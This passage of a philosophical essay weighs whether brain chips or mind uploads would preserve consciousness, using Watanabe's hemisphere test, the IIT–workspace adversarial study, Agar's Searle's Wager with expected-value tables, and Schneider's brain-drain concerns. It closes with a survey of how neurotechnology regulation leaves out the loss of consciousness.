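This arrangement has a clear advantage over the chip test because the witness is a whole living hemisphere, and a sceptic has little reason to doubt that it is conscious and can introspect. She can still doubt whether the hemisphere would know what was happening in the device.

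An ordinary visual implant stimulates living cortex, which may well produce the resulting experience by itself. Watanabe has to show that the living hemisphere isn't doing the same with signals from the device. He assumes that a healthy brain is a "master-master" system, in which each hemisphere produces the experience of its own half of the scene without sending the other a full copy. If the person sees the left side in rich detail, and the fibres to the living hemisphere don't carry all that detail, the experience must arise in the device.

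But the living hemisphere can report only what reaches it. Let *X* be the object in front of the device, *C* the signals that cross the connection, and *R* the living hemisphere's report. If the report depends on the object only through those signals, then

*I*(*X*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *C*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. If an apple and a pear send identical signals across, the living hemisphere can only guess which is there. If they send different signals, it can name the fruit whether or not the device experiences anything. The same applies to its judgement that the scene looks unified, which an unconscious device could cause by sending the right signals. Letting the device help to produce the person's speech wouldn't solve the problem, since the living hemisphere would no longer be the only witness.

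In *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, Watanabe (2014) says that if the device is conscious, it should be possible to find two objects that the person can tell apart by experience but not by what crosses the connection. He describes this as "clearly violating the law of physics", yet thinks it probably happens in healthy brains already. He explains this by proposing that consciousness consists of chaotic fluctuations in neural activity that spread through the whole system but that nobody could decode as ordinary information. Trusting the test would require accepting these large assumptions.

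Watanabe also suggests an experiment on animals with both hemispheres alive. Researchers would cut the fibres between the hemispheres and install an artificial link that could filter out the fluctuations. If an animal could match objects on its left and right only when the fluctuations got through, he would count this as strong support for his hypothesis. The result would be good evidence that the fluctuations help the hemispheres work together, but the animal might need them for the task even if they had nothing to do with experience.

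A living hemisphere can be just as hard to test for consciousness. In hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect half of the brain but preserve its blood supply. Scientific American reports that networks in the disconnected half remain surprisingly intact, but the half has no way to communicate whether it experiences anything.

Watanabe's work was still theoretical when Research Features interviewed him for *Rethinking our consciousness* in 2022. He thought the hardware might be ready in a decade or so if development of the interface went well, but expected it to be harder to get a simulated network to behave like a mammal's brain. He was still arguing for the test in *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024).

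### Anaesthetizing the brain while the implant runs

Another proposal is to anaesthetize the patient's living brain, leave a large implant running, and ask her afterwards whether she experienced anything. If the living tissue was unconscious, any experience during that time must have been the implant's.

Her answer would depend on what the implant had recorded. An unconscious implant could store a detailed record of the operating theatre, and after waking she might recall it as something she had lived through. A commenter on Schneider's reply raises this danger about memories passed from a robot to a living brain. If the implant was conscious but stored nothing, she would have no memory of its experience and would say that she had felt nothing. If the implant could speak during the operation, the doctors could question it directly, but they would be relying on reports from an artificial system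 working without any conscious tissue.

### Testing the theories on living brains

If no test on the patient can show whether she has lost consciousness, scientists might find the right theory of consciousness and apply it to her chips. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 candidate theories based on the biology of the brain, and a broader count in 2024 that found more than 200.

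In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested two of the best-known theories of consciousness. Advocates of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as a pass, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants watched for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head in another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

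Advocates of IIT look for consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. Workspace theorists give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which they think "ignites" as it broadcasts information.

| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person is seeing? | Best at the back, with nothing added by the front | In the prefrontal cortex too | They could read the type of image in both places, but which way a face was turned mostly only at the back |
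| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image is visible | A burst when the image appears and another when it goes | Some activity at the back lasted, and the prefrontal cortex had the first burst but not the second |
| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, throughout | The back and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The main planned measure supported neither theory, though a further analysis found brief links to the prefrontal cortex |

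The most serious problem for workspace theory was the absence of the second burst of activity it predicted. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 electrodes in the relevant prefrontal regions recorded both bursts. Electrodes in visual areas did, so the method could detect the pattern. The main problem for IIT was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex, but only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where it should have appeared, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

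Advocates of IIT say the results support their claim that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness, and suggest that the sparse electrodes may explain the missing synchrony. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* says that neither IIT's nor workspace theory's central prediction fully held up, and that workspace advocates have published their own interpretation of the data. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict. The dispute had already turned bitter in 2023, when more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

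The failures count against particular claims about where and when things happen in the brain, but much less against either theory's central ideas, which Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge are hard to test directly. A theorist could place the workspace in another part of the cortex and keep the rest of the theory. Further tests may limit such revisions, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice. But the patient needs to know whether the central idea is true, because her chips could carry out a workspace wherever it was in the brain.

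### Evidence from brains and conclusions about chips

Suppose workspace theory had passed every test. Scientists could still disagree about whether broadcasting information in the right way is enough for consciousness, or is enough only when living neurons do the broadcasting. Every participant had living neurons, so the results would fit both views, as with Papineau's properties P and S. In the formula for the chip test, the two probabilities would be equal, so the odds would not change however many volunteers took part. Testing a silicon system with the same organization would only bring back the problem with reports.

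Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish two types of biological naturalism. According to the first, a machine could process information just as a brain does and still lack consciousness. They accept that this could be true but call it scientifically inert, because no experiment could support it. They add that its defenders must also doubt a blind patient who reports seeing something when electrodes stimulate his visual cortex. But its defenders can accept his report, because the electrodes stimulate living tissue, which on this view can produce the experience. Doubt would be reasonable if the visual cortex itself were silicon.

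On the second type, biology matters because it lets brains process information in ways that machines can't match. Experiments can test this, but its defenders have to show both that some feature is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig think existing proposals establish at most one of the two. Experiments have linked consciousness to the way dendrites combine signals, for instance, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same. Conversely, neurons vary continuously while digital computers work in steps, and in a chaotic system a tiny rounding error can grow until a simulation behaves quite differently from the brain it copies. But weather is chaotic too, and a computer that gets next month's storms wrong can still model the climate well, so defenders would still have to show that consciousness depends on the details a computer gets wrong.

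This kind of research could still help the patient. If people reliably lost consciousness whenever a certain process in their dendrites stopped, her engineers would know that they had to reproduce that process, but not whether reproducing it in silicon was enough.

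## Searle's Wager and the rationality of taking the risk

No test yet proposed can establish whether the patient's chips support experience, so she has to decide about the operation while still in doubt. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that the doubt itself is a reason to refuse. He introduced this argument, Searle's Wager, in *Humanity's End* (2010). *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar 2011) restates it as a bet between Searle and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to exchange neurons for electronics until they are millions of times more intelligent. Agar answered a critic in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012) and published another version of the argument in 2014.

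Kurzweil's hopes depend on computers being capable of conscious thought, which Searle denies. Agar leaves the dispute open. He points out that Kurzweil himself concedes that objective measurement can't fully resolve questions about consciousness, so reasonable people can disagree. A superintelligent upload might one day find the answer, but people have to decide about uploading before they have that intelligence.

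### Two choices and two hypotheses

Agar sets out the bet in a table, given here in shortened form.

| Choice | Kurzweil is right: the upload is you, and conscious | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Stay biological | You live, with enhancements that leave your brain intact, but miss out on greater ones | You live, with the same enhancements, and escape replacement by an unconscious machine |
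| Upload and destroy your brain | You live longer, free of disease and with a far greater intellect | You are dead |

Agar counts the failed upload as death because, from the inside, it would be no different from being shot. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, considers the objection that a person might survive without consciousness, as people in a coma seem to. He replies that this would lack the essential part of what makes survival worthwhile. That seems right if the loss of consciousness is permanent, though a parent might still slightly prefer an unconscious upload that looked after her children to no upload at all.

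Agar models his table on Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because even a small chance of eternal paradise outweighs the burden of a lifetime's worship. Agar doesn't endorse Pascal's argument. An infinite reward would make the exact probability irrelevant as long as it wasn't zero, but nothing in Agar's table is infinite, so the size of the risk matters. Pascal's critics object that he leaves out other possible gods, such as one who punishes belief. Agar thinks his wager avoids this problem because a person either survives uploading or doesn't.

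The upload might also be conscious but be someone else, a possibility Hauskeller raises in a review quoted in an online discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*. Or it might be conscious and miserable. A commenter on *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* passes on the writer Gwern's worry that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies. The value of a successful upload must therefore be an average over good and bad conscious futures.

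Another commenter argues that if nobody could detect a loss of consciousness, people could also invent the opposite risk, that their minds will silently vanish unless they upload. But the risk from uploading is more credible, because Searle and others have given reasons to think that a computer might lack consciousness, while nobody has given a reason to think that staying biological would remove it.

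### What refusing would cost

The wager works only if a person would lose a great deal from a failed upload and gain fairly little from a successful one. Agar argues that both are true.

Agar expects that people who refuse to upload will have other ways to live long and well by the time uploading is possible. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey hopes that medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. Agar claims only that this is likely to happen before uploading, which would require completely understanding the brain and finding a way to turn everything relevant about it into computation. Someone who could live for a thousand years in good health would have far more to lose by uploading than people do now.

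Agar also thinks the extra benefits of uploading would matter less to people than their size suggests. He compares a one-in-ten chance of $1 million with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. The expected return is $100,000 in both cases, but most people prefer the first because $100 million isn't a hundred times as good to them as $1 million. Similarly, modest enhancements would already let people live longer, avoid disease, learn languages easily and play better bridge, and people have few desires that only a vastly greater intellect could satisfy.

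The lottery is an imperfect comparison. Its larger prize is a hundred times less likely than the smaller one, whereas someone might reasonably give uploading an 80 per cent chance of success. But someone whose upload fails loses everything, not just the price of a ticket. The example still makes it plausible that a mind a million times as intelligent wouldn't have a life a million times as good.

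Uploading could even make life worse by the standards of the person who chose it. Agar suspects that most parents would find the prospect of no longer caring about their children as chilling as the prospect of being unable to protect them. *Weak transhumanism* describes his related concern that a radically enhanced person would find her earlier life and achievements boring and irrelevant.

### The wager in numbers

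Danaher (2011), in *Should we Upload Our Minds?*, puts the argument in terms of expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. Let death be worth 0, staying biological 1 and a successful upload *u*, and let *p* be the chance that the upload would not be conscious. The expected value of uploading is then

(1 − *p*) × *u* + *p* × 0 = (1 − *p*)*u*

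Staying is worth 1 whoever is right, so uploading has the higher expected value when (1 − *p*)*u* is more than 1.

| Chance that the upload is not conscious | How good a successful upload must be |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 1.01 times as good as staying |
| 10% | More than 1.11 times |
| 20% | More than 1.25 times |
| 50% | More than 2 times |
| 90% | More than 10 times |

Danaher asked whether Agar could do without agreed figures by showing that death is much worse than staying and that a successful upload is not much better. He found that this worked for a range of values but couldn't prove it in general. It fails, for example, if *u*, the value of a successful upload, is 1.05 and *p*, the risk of death, is 1 per cent, because uploading is then worth about 1.04 and is better than staying. Staying is the better choice at every level of risk only if a successful upload is no better than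 staying.

The mere possibility of death doesn't make uploading irrational, but Agar says that a 20 per cent credence in Searle's view, or even less, is enough to do so. At 20 per cent, this amounts to claiming that a successful upload would be at most a quarter better than not uploading. Kurzweil would presumably say the benefit is much greater.

The prospect of a long biological life supports Agar's estimate. Suppose that only years of good life matter and that a successful upload would add 500. For someone who would otherwise have 50 good years, *u* is 11, and uploading is worth it unless the chance of failure exceeds about 91 per cent. For someone who would otherwise have 1,000, *u* is 1.5 and the limit falls to about 33 per cent.

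The risk of uploading may also increase with its benefits. Agar notes that much of the brain's unconscious processing, such as working out the path of a tennis ball, is very fast compared with conscious thought. He wonders whether consciousness has a maximum speed, in which case an upload that thought a million times faster might experience nothing. Engineers could slow it down, but that would remove much of the reason for uploading. The suggestion is speculative, since unconscious processes differ from conscious ones in more than speed. Still, a person can't assume that the fastest upload would be as safe as one that ran at the speed of a brain.

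### People with little to lose

Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone who is dying and has no other treatment. If staying is worth *s* instead of 1, uploading is better when (1 − *p*)*u* exceeds *s*. Someone with a few months left might put *s* at 0.02. Even if a successful upload were only as good as an ordinary healthy life (*u* = 1), uploading would then be better for her unless *p*, the chance of failure, was above 98 per cent.

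Hauskeller objects that refusing to upload is not a safe bet for mortals, since people want to upload to escape death. Agar replies that life extension will probably come first. Danaher (2014), in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?*, finds this puzzling, because someone facing the decision will either have life-extending treatment or not, whichever was likely to arrive first. He suggests that Agar might mean that a dying person should accept a temporary treatment and hope to live until a better one appears. If this gave her a 30 per cent chance of a full recovery, *s* would be about 0.3, and she should upload only if the chance of failure was below about 70 per cent. Her hope of a cure therefore weakens the case for uploading but doesn't remove it.

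She could also wait until she dies to upload. The discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* compares uploading to cryonics, in which companies freeze people after death in the hope that someone can revive them. It predicts that people will upload either after death or by a method that leaves the brain intact. Someone who has already died has nothing to lose by being scanned, unless the upload's life might be worse than none. But waiting until death isn't possible with gradual replacement, which needs a working brain.

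Uploading a copy while keeping the original also avoids the personal risk, but Agar opposes it because he thinks a stable society is unlikely if uploads keep growing more powerful while biological people stay much the same. He also expects many people to upload, even though he considers it irrational.

These predictions are a problem for the wager. If most people upload and the uploads treat everyone else badly, staying biological may be worth much less than 1. With *s* at 0.5 and a 10 per cent chance of failure, uploading would be the better bet even if an upload's life were 0.6 times as good as a secure biological one. Agar's warning about copies gives society a reason to prevent mass uploading, but if prevention fails, it could also give an individual a reason to upload.

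### Levy's objections

Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, argues that a rule against doing anything that might kill you can't guide action, because it forbids too much. He was responding to Agar's claim in his book that the wager requires only a probability above zero that Searle is right. Some of Levy's examples, reported in the second part of Danaher's series for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, are crossing the road, genetic modification and even the neural implants that Agar accepts. Agar assumes that the brain consists of fairly separate modules, so surgeons can replace one without disturbing the others. If that is wrong, replacing a single part could end the person's consciousness, and the rule would forbid the implants too.

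Levy is right about the rule. But in his 2011 paper, which repeats the sentence Levy criticizes, Agar also grants that a tiny chance of death might not be enough and asks readers to consider how good Searle's arguments are. Danaher had never read Agar as relying on the absolute rule. He thought the argument was about risks above some threshold, or about uploading being much riskier than not uploading.

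Levy also accuses Agar of switching between two points of view, as Danaher explains in the first part of the series for IEET. Agar judges the loss from the point of view of future people who can already live for centuries, but the gain from ours. Many people today would take a certain £1 million over a 1 per cent chance of £150 million, although the gamble has the higher expected return. A multimillionaire might choose differently, since another million would hardly change her life. Similarly, people who already have perfect health and excellent memories might want benefits that only uploading could give them.

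Agar considered a similar point about rich people and replied that we can't adopt the standpoint of a superintelligence before becoming one. But by his own account, the people who face the choice will already have had many enhancements, so their standpoint is the relevant one. Their view is hard to predict. They might value a greater intellect more than we do, but their long lives would also give them more to lose.

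*On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* raises a deeper problem with estimating *u*. It describes radical enhancement as a transformative choice, meaning roughly that a person can't grasp what the result would be like until she has experienced it. Bostrom asks readers to imagine a being that is as much more sophisticated than humans as humans are than beetles, and nobody can imagine what living as that being would be like. If enhancement is transformative in this sense, neither Kurzweil's very high estimate of *u* nor Agar's low one has a good basis.

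Levy's third objection is that uploading is probably less likely to kill people than Agar recognizes. This would strengthen the case for uploading, since even a slight improvement would be worth a 1 per cent risk. But a figure that low would be hard to defend, because the risk includes every way an upload could lack experience, not just the one Searle argues for. Integrated information theory might be true, consciousness might depend on the brain's fields or rhythms, or the upload might leave out some important part of what neurons do.

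### Agar's reply

In his reply to Levy, Agar concedes that the probabilities matter but argues that the risk is still high enough. He relies on a principle of epistemic modesty: if people who know as much as you do and have no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. Searle and his critics have access to the same facts and arguments, and no experiment has settled their dispute. Agar adds that belief in conscious computers partly depends on other disputed doctrines, such as physicalism, which he accepts but admits could be false.

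Danaher agrees that such dependence lowers the overall probability, but warns that one can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough uncertain assumptions. If five independent assumptions are each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all of them are true is 59 per cent. The calculation is misleading if the assumptions support one another, or if the conclusion could be true without some of them. For instance, a person could reject physicalism and still agree with Chalmers that silicon isomorphs are conscious.

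Agar shows what taking an opponent seriously involves by imagining an all-knowing being who offers you a bet on your philosophical beliefs. You win a little money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that physicalism is true but wouldn't bet his life on it. Danaher complains that this merely restates Searle's Wager in a more general form.

The bet is also misleadingly easy to refuse because the prize is so small. If the money would make your life 0.01 per cent better, you should decline unless your chance of being wrong is below about 0.01 per cent. Refusing therefore shows only that you are less than about 99.99 per cent certain. If Kurzweil is right, uploading offers a much larger prize, and people already accept small risks of death for much smaller benefits.

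Modesty should apply to the benefits of uploading as well as the risks, because intelligent people disagree about how good an upload's life would be, just as they disagree about whether it would be conscious. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance to Agar's view that a successful upload is about as good as staying, and a 20 per cent chance to a more optimistic view that it is ten times as good. Her *u* is then 2.8, and she should upload unless the chance of failure is above about 64 per cent. If the optimistic view were that uploading is a thousand times as good, it would dominate the calculation even if she gave it only a 1 per cent chance. The wager would then resemble Pascal's again, but with the enormous reward on the side of uploading. To avoid this, Agar has to insist that there is a limit to how good any upload's life could be for the person deciding.

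Agar's reply to Levy defends such a limit. Kurzweil expects uploaded intelligence to spread until it fills the universe. Agar answers that this might mean merging into something like a hive mind, with much less individuality and with values that would seem alien to us. Danaher sees some merit in this, though he notes that an upload needn't expand so dramatically. But if it stays recognizably human, its advantage over a long, healthy and enhanced biological life is less clear. The argument doesn't rule out an upload between these extremes, perhaps one that can make backups of itself and think somewhat faster.

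### Applying the wager to gradual replacement

In the first part of his later series, Danaher says that the wager concerns copying and transferring a mind, not gradually replacing the brain. Agar's own definition of uploading is broader and includes the decisive event in a series of replacements, when electronic circuits become the main vehicle of a person's psychology and the remaining neurons become accessories. He allows that this event may be vague or spread over several operations.

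Agar does not object to stopping earlier. He thinks people will want to replace peripheral parts of their minds, such as those that process visual information, but should keep the parts responsible for the thinking they consider essential to their conscious experience. But if experience needs living tissue, replacing the visual cortex could remove a patient's experience of colour long before electronics did most of her thinking. An implant in the eye would be a better example of a peripheral replacement.

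He also compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease, but without the failures at familiar tasks that tend to make people aware of their decline.

#### One doubt shared by every step

It is tempting to think that a hundred small operations must be riskier than one. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of ending the patient's consciousness, the chance that at least one would do so is

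1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The risk of infection or surgical mistakes accumulates with each operation, but the risk that silicon can't support experience does not. Silicon either can or can't support experience, and the answer is the same for every operation. A 10 per cent chance that it can't is therefore still 10 per cent at the end, however many operations the surgeons perform.

The patient faces both kinds of risk. If each of *n* operations also has an independent chance *e* of ending her consciousness through some mistake, her chance of finishing with her experience intact is

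(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)ⁿ

This is about 81 per cent when *p* is 10 per cent, *e* is 0.1 per cent and there are 100 operations. Better surgery would bring it closer to 90 per cent, but never above.

#### What the early steps would cost

Dividing the operation into steps does reduce how much the patient stakes at once. Let *g* be what a step would add to the value of her life if silicon works, and *l* what it would take away if silicon doesn't. If the step brings her no benefit when silicon fails, it is worth taking when

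(1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*

At a 10 per cent risk, the possible gain has to be more than a ninth of the possible loss. If the loss is spread evenly over 100 steps, each step puts a hundredth of her experience at risk, so it has to make her life at least 0.11 per cent better. The gains over all 100 steps must total 11 per cent, the same as for uploading in one go.

Small steps are therefore no better a bet if gains and losses build up evenly. The calculation is also the same whether experience would fade or stop suddenly at some unknown step. In the first operation, a 10 per cent chance of losing a hundredth of her experience carries the same expected loss as a 0.1 per cent chance of losing all of it.

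The gains and losses would vary from step to step, which is the best reason to consider each step separately. A chip that replaces tissue already destroyed by a stroke puts no working tissue at risk and may restore abilities the person has lost. Similarly, if surgeons replaced only the neurons that the patient's disease had killed or was about to kill, she would lose little that she could have kept. Replacing healthy neurons to think faster is a much worse bet, because she would risk experience she could otherwise have had for years. The last steps would probably be the worst bet for someone who already had most of the enhancements she wanted.

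Even replacing dead tissue might carry a risk. If Mogensen is right, adding enough chips could make it indeterminate whether the patient was conscious at all, so leaving some of the damage unrepaired could be safer than repairing all of it.

#### Learning, stopping and going back

Early steps would be more valuable if the patient could learn from them whether to continue. Her surgeons could learn a great deal about keeping chips working in living tissue. If this reduced *e* from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the total risk over 100 operations would fall from about 19 to 11 per cent. But if the chips copied her neurons' signals well, she would learn little about *p* from her own reports. A long record of successful operations could therefore make her feel safer about both risks when it had reduced only one.

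Stopping would keep any loss from growing, but the patient might find it harder to stop as she went on. As with Levy's millionaire, each enhancement could change what she regarded as an ordinary life and make the next one look more attractive. If the chips did not support consciousness, she would also make each decision with less conscious experience than before, while sincerely reporting that nothing was missing. *Weak transhumanism* proposes moderate enhancement as a path to radical enhancement. A person who wanted to stop partway along such a path would do better to choose the stopping point before starting.

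Reversing the replacement could limit the damage further. In one of Agar's thought experiments, scientists remove the parts of a person's brain that do arithmetic, install an implant and preserve the tissue perfectly so that they can put it back. Suppose someone with 50 years to live replaces half her brain, and that she would lose half her experience if silicon can't support consciousness. She would then lose half the value of her remaining life if the change were permanent, but only a tenth if she could return to living tissue after ten years.

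She would need a reason to go back, though, and her own experience might never give her one. She would then have to find it elsewhere, such as in new evidence for a theory that implies her chips are unsuitable. The preserved tissue would also lack ten years of changes that the rest of her brain had gone through. The patient's original neurons, by contrast, were dying when the surgeons removed them, so she could go back only to newly grown tissue.

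## Precautions proposed for brain enhancement

Most customers of the clinic that Schneider imagines would be healthy, unlike the patient with the chips, whose brain is dying. As she described it to Horgan, the Center for Mind Design sells "Human Calculator", which gives people a savant's mathematical ability, and "Zen Garden", which gives them a Zen master's meditative states. If clinical trials go well, it will also sell Merge, which would move all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Schneider asks what you would buy if everything in the shop were medically safe.

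### Brain drain and Schneider's advice

Schneider uses "brain drain" for the danger that someone who replaces too much of her brain with microchips will at some point kill herself, because the self may depend on a working brain. This could happen even if chips support consciousness, since Merge might produce a fully conscious being who isn't the customer. The customer would still lose all experience, because she would no longer exist.

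Whether brain drain is a real danger depends on what a person is, and Turner and Schneider consider the main answers. If the customer is essentially her brain and body, Merge would end her life. If she has a soul, she needs some reason to think it would stay with the enhanced brain. If what matters is the continuity of her memories, beliefs and personality, she could survive a move to silicon, as long as the enhancements didn't change these too drastically.

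Other philosophers deny that there is a self, so on their view Merge could not destroy one. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from Schneider's book, points out that someone who believes this might still buy enhancements, hoping to be succeeded by a being with a higher form of consciousness. This buyer could ignore brain drain, but the purchase would be pointless if the successor were not conscious.

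Because philosophers have argued about the self for centuries without agreeing, Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility", or not staking your life on any one of these theories. Schneider told Horgan that, to be safe, she would stick to slow biological enhancements, which wouldn't damage her brain or radically change her abilities in a short time. She thinks people should be very careful about adding even one chip. But if a brain tumour gave her a month to live, she might "make a leap of faith" and try some. She might also enhance herself radically after hundreds of years if she longed for a change, knowing that it could end her existence.

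Agar's expected-value argument supports the woman's choice in the tumour case, where she has little to lose. It gives less support to her choice in the other case, because someone who has already lived for centuries in good health may have centuries left. There, she would be taking the risk because she wanted a different kind of life.

The warning about a single chip seems too broad. Most of the risk to consciousness comes from removing or disabling living tissue, and an implant that only reads signals from the motor cortex does neither, apart from any surgical damage. Before buying Human Calculator, a customer should find out whether the chip would work alongside the tissue she already uses for arithmetic or replace it.

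### Designs that limit the loss

Turner and Schneider draw the same distinction. They say AI components should "supplement the workings of intact brain tissue" rather than destroy it and move its work to the cloud. The table compares this precaution with four others that the clinic could adopt.

| Precaution | What it would require | Views that support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add chips without removing tissue | A way to connect the chips that leaves the brain working | Biological naturalism, IIT and field theories | The customer might become a passenger |
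| Keep a living duplicate of each replaced part | Tissue that stays healthy and can take over again | The same views | She may never notice a reason to switch back |
| Leave regions closely tied to consciousness alone | Agreement about which regions these are | Theories that place consciousness in particular regions | The theories name different regions |
| Test devices before approval | Long studies of users' abilities, reports and brain activity | Illusionism, and Godfrey-Smith's view | Tests would miss a loss that left reports unchanged |
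| Use living tissue instead of silicon | New neurons that connect and behave properly | Biological naturalism | The new tissue would be no faster than the old |

A functionalist who accepts Chalmers's argument needs none of these precautions in principle. She would do better to pay for chips that copy her neurons more accurately, and would want them tested for accuracy. She might still keep a living duplicate in case a chip broke.

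The right arrangement for the duplicate depends on the theory of consciousness. Under IIT, the clinic should leave it connected, since even silent neurons contribute to consciousness if they could affect the rest of the brain. If Godfrey-Smith is right about brain rhythms, the tissue would also have to be active. Freezing the duplicate would satisfy neither view while the chip was running, but it would let the customer return to living tissue later.

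Sparing the regions tied to consciousness is difficult because theories disagree about which regions those are. Advocates of IIT would protect the back of the cortex, and workspace theorists would protect the prefrontal cortex. Seth's account gives a reason to protect the brainstem and the areas that monitor the body. A clinic that took all of these theories seriously could replace little besides the cerebellum. It would have difficulty offering a version of Human Calculator that replaced tissue, because people do arithmetic largely with the cortex.

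Testing protects people best if any loss of consciousness would change what they do or say. Illusionists think a thorough enough test of brain function leaves nothing else to check. If IIT or Searle's view is correct, Merge could pass every such test and still leave nobody conscious. Schneider also suggests that silicon might support consciousness even if carbon nanotubes don't, so the clinic would need new trials whenever it changed materials.

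Living tissue avoids that problem and fits Schneider's preference for biological enhancement. But it can't achieve the goal of Merge, which is to move the mind to the cloud.

### Gordon and Seth on enhancement implants

In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Gordon and Seth (2024) ask whether people should develop implants for healthy users if the engineering problems can be solved. They discuss six concerns. Hackers or companies could gain access to people's thoughts. Expensive implants could give the rich a mental advantage that helps them become richer, while cheap ones used by everybody could make people think alike. Implants might also make their users less authentic or their achievements less valuable. An implant could override or misread what its user wants, perhaps without her realizing, or work so well that she becomes responsible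 for more than she can cope with.

Loss of consciousness isn't on the list, even though Seth doubts that nonliving systems can be conscious. This is probably because the essay concerns electrodes that record from the brain or stimulate it. These don't replace the living tissue, which on Seth's view is the source of experience.

One of their remarks does apply to Merge. They think a person's experience of being a particular self is always changing, but gradually enough that there is no reason to expect her to notice. If that is right, a customer whose experience shrank a little each month for five years might not notice either, so her satisfaction would be poor evidence that Merge was safe.

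They also note that social media already exposes people's data and manipulates them from outside the skull. They say putting a device inside still seems so significant because no further boundaries remain after that. For someone worried about losing conscious experience, however, removing healthy brain tissue crosses another boundary.

Gordon and Seth want a "middle way" between unrestricted development and a ban on all non-medical uses. They approve of proposals to test the psychological effects of enhancement implants extensively and to regulate the implants as if they were medical devices.

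### What the rules cover

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It isn't legally binding, but according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, UNESCO asks companies and research organizations, as well as governments, to consider its provisions. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) reports that the recommendation emphasizes dignity, rights and freedom of thought, meaning that people should keep control over their minds and bodies.

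According to a summary by the Canadian, German and British commissions for UNESCO, governments should make sure their rules on enhancement don't worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity. Healthy children shouldn't receive neurotechnology to improve their performance. Employers may use it only if workers agree in advance and can withdraw at any time.

These provisions would usefully prevent the Center for Mind Design from selling Human Calculator to a healthy ten-year-old, and employers from making Merge a condition of promotion. But a right to withdraw would do little for a worker in her fourth year of Merge if surgeons had already removed most of the brain tissue she would need to reverse the process.

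The summary mainly covers privacy, consent, coercion and fair access. It mentions that data on eye movements or heart rate might reveal a person's level of consciousness, but does not list loss of consciousness among the risks of enhancement.

Medical-device rules provide less guidance on enhancement. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2021 guidance on brain implants covers only those that restore movement or sensation to people with paralysis or amputations, and manufacturers don't have to follow it. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, found no clear and specific regulation of non-medical implants anywhere. The European Union has put devices that stimulate healthy people's brains from outside the head in its highest risk category, but has deferred rules on implants.

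The European rules come closest to addressing a loss of consciousness, because they require makers of these external devices to reduce psychological risks and long-term changes in brain function as far as possible. A regulator could reasonably count the disappearance of experience as a psychological risk, but the manufacturer would still need a way to detect it. The rules also would not cover Merge, which depends on implants.

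The omission also seems unlikely to be corrected soon. In September 2026, Botes, Lavazza and Ray wrote in *Legal and ethical reforms for neurotechnological advancements in the global south* that the global rules on neurotechnology "are being written now". The questions they called urgent were mental privacy, cognitive liberty, identity, autonomy and equitable access. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, a 2025 research review, found that writers discussed justice most often, but their suggestions for regulation mostly concerned safety and privacy.

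Regulators can reasonably start with these problems, since no implant in use replaces a working part of the cortex. But the clinic could release Merge as a series of small products, each with good privacy settings and a signed consent form. Regulators could prepare for this by requiring separate approval for any device that removes or disables healthy brain tissue.

### Proposals for stricter rules

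Turner and Schneider want an agency such as the FDA to regulate brain enhancements and require sellers to explain the dispute about personal identity, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks. They suggest counselling modelled on genetic testing at many American medical centres, where patients see a counsellor before the test and again when the results arrive. A Merge customer would also need to hear about the dispute over consciousness. A counsellor couldn't tell her who was right, but would keep her from assuming that the engineers had settled the matter.

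Bublitz and colleagues propose that every non-medical implant should pass a Mental Impact Assessment before it goes on sale. Researchers would look for subtle changes in thought, feeling and behaviour under realistic conditions, partly by interviewing users in detail about their experience. They would keep monitoring the device after its release, since some effects appear only after many people have used it for a long time. Until the assessment exists and regulators have resolved other concerns, Bublitz and colleagues want a moratorium on selling such implants, along with a ban on selling them for children.

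They also argue that companies shouldn't own implants that have become part of someone's body, because the law doesn't let anyone own another person's body parts. This principle would be very hard to apply to Merge, because by the fifth year the parts doing the customer's thinking would be on the company's servers.

### The case against precaution

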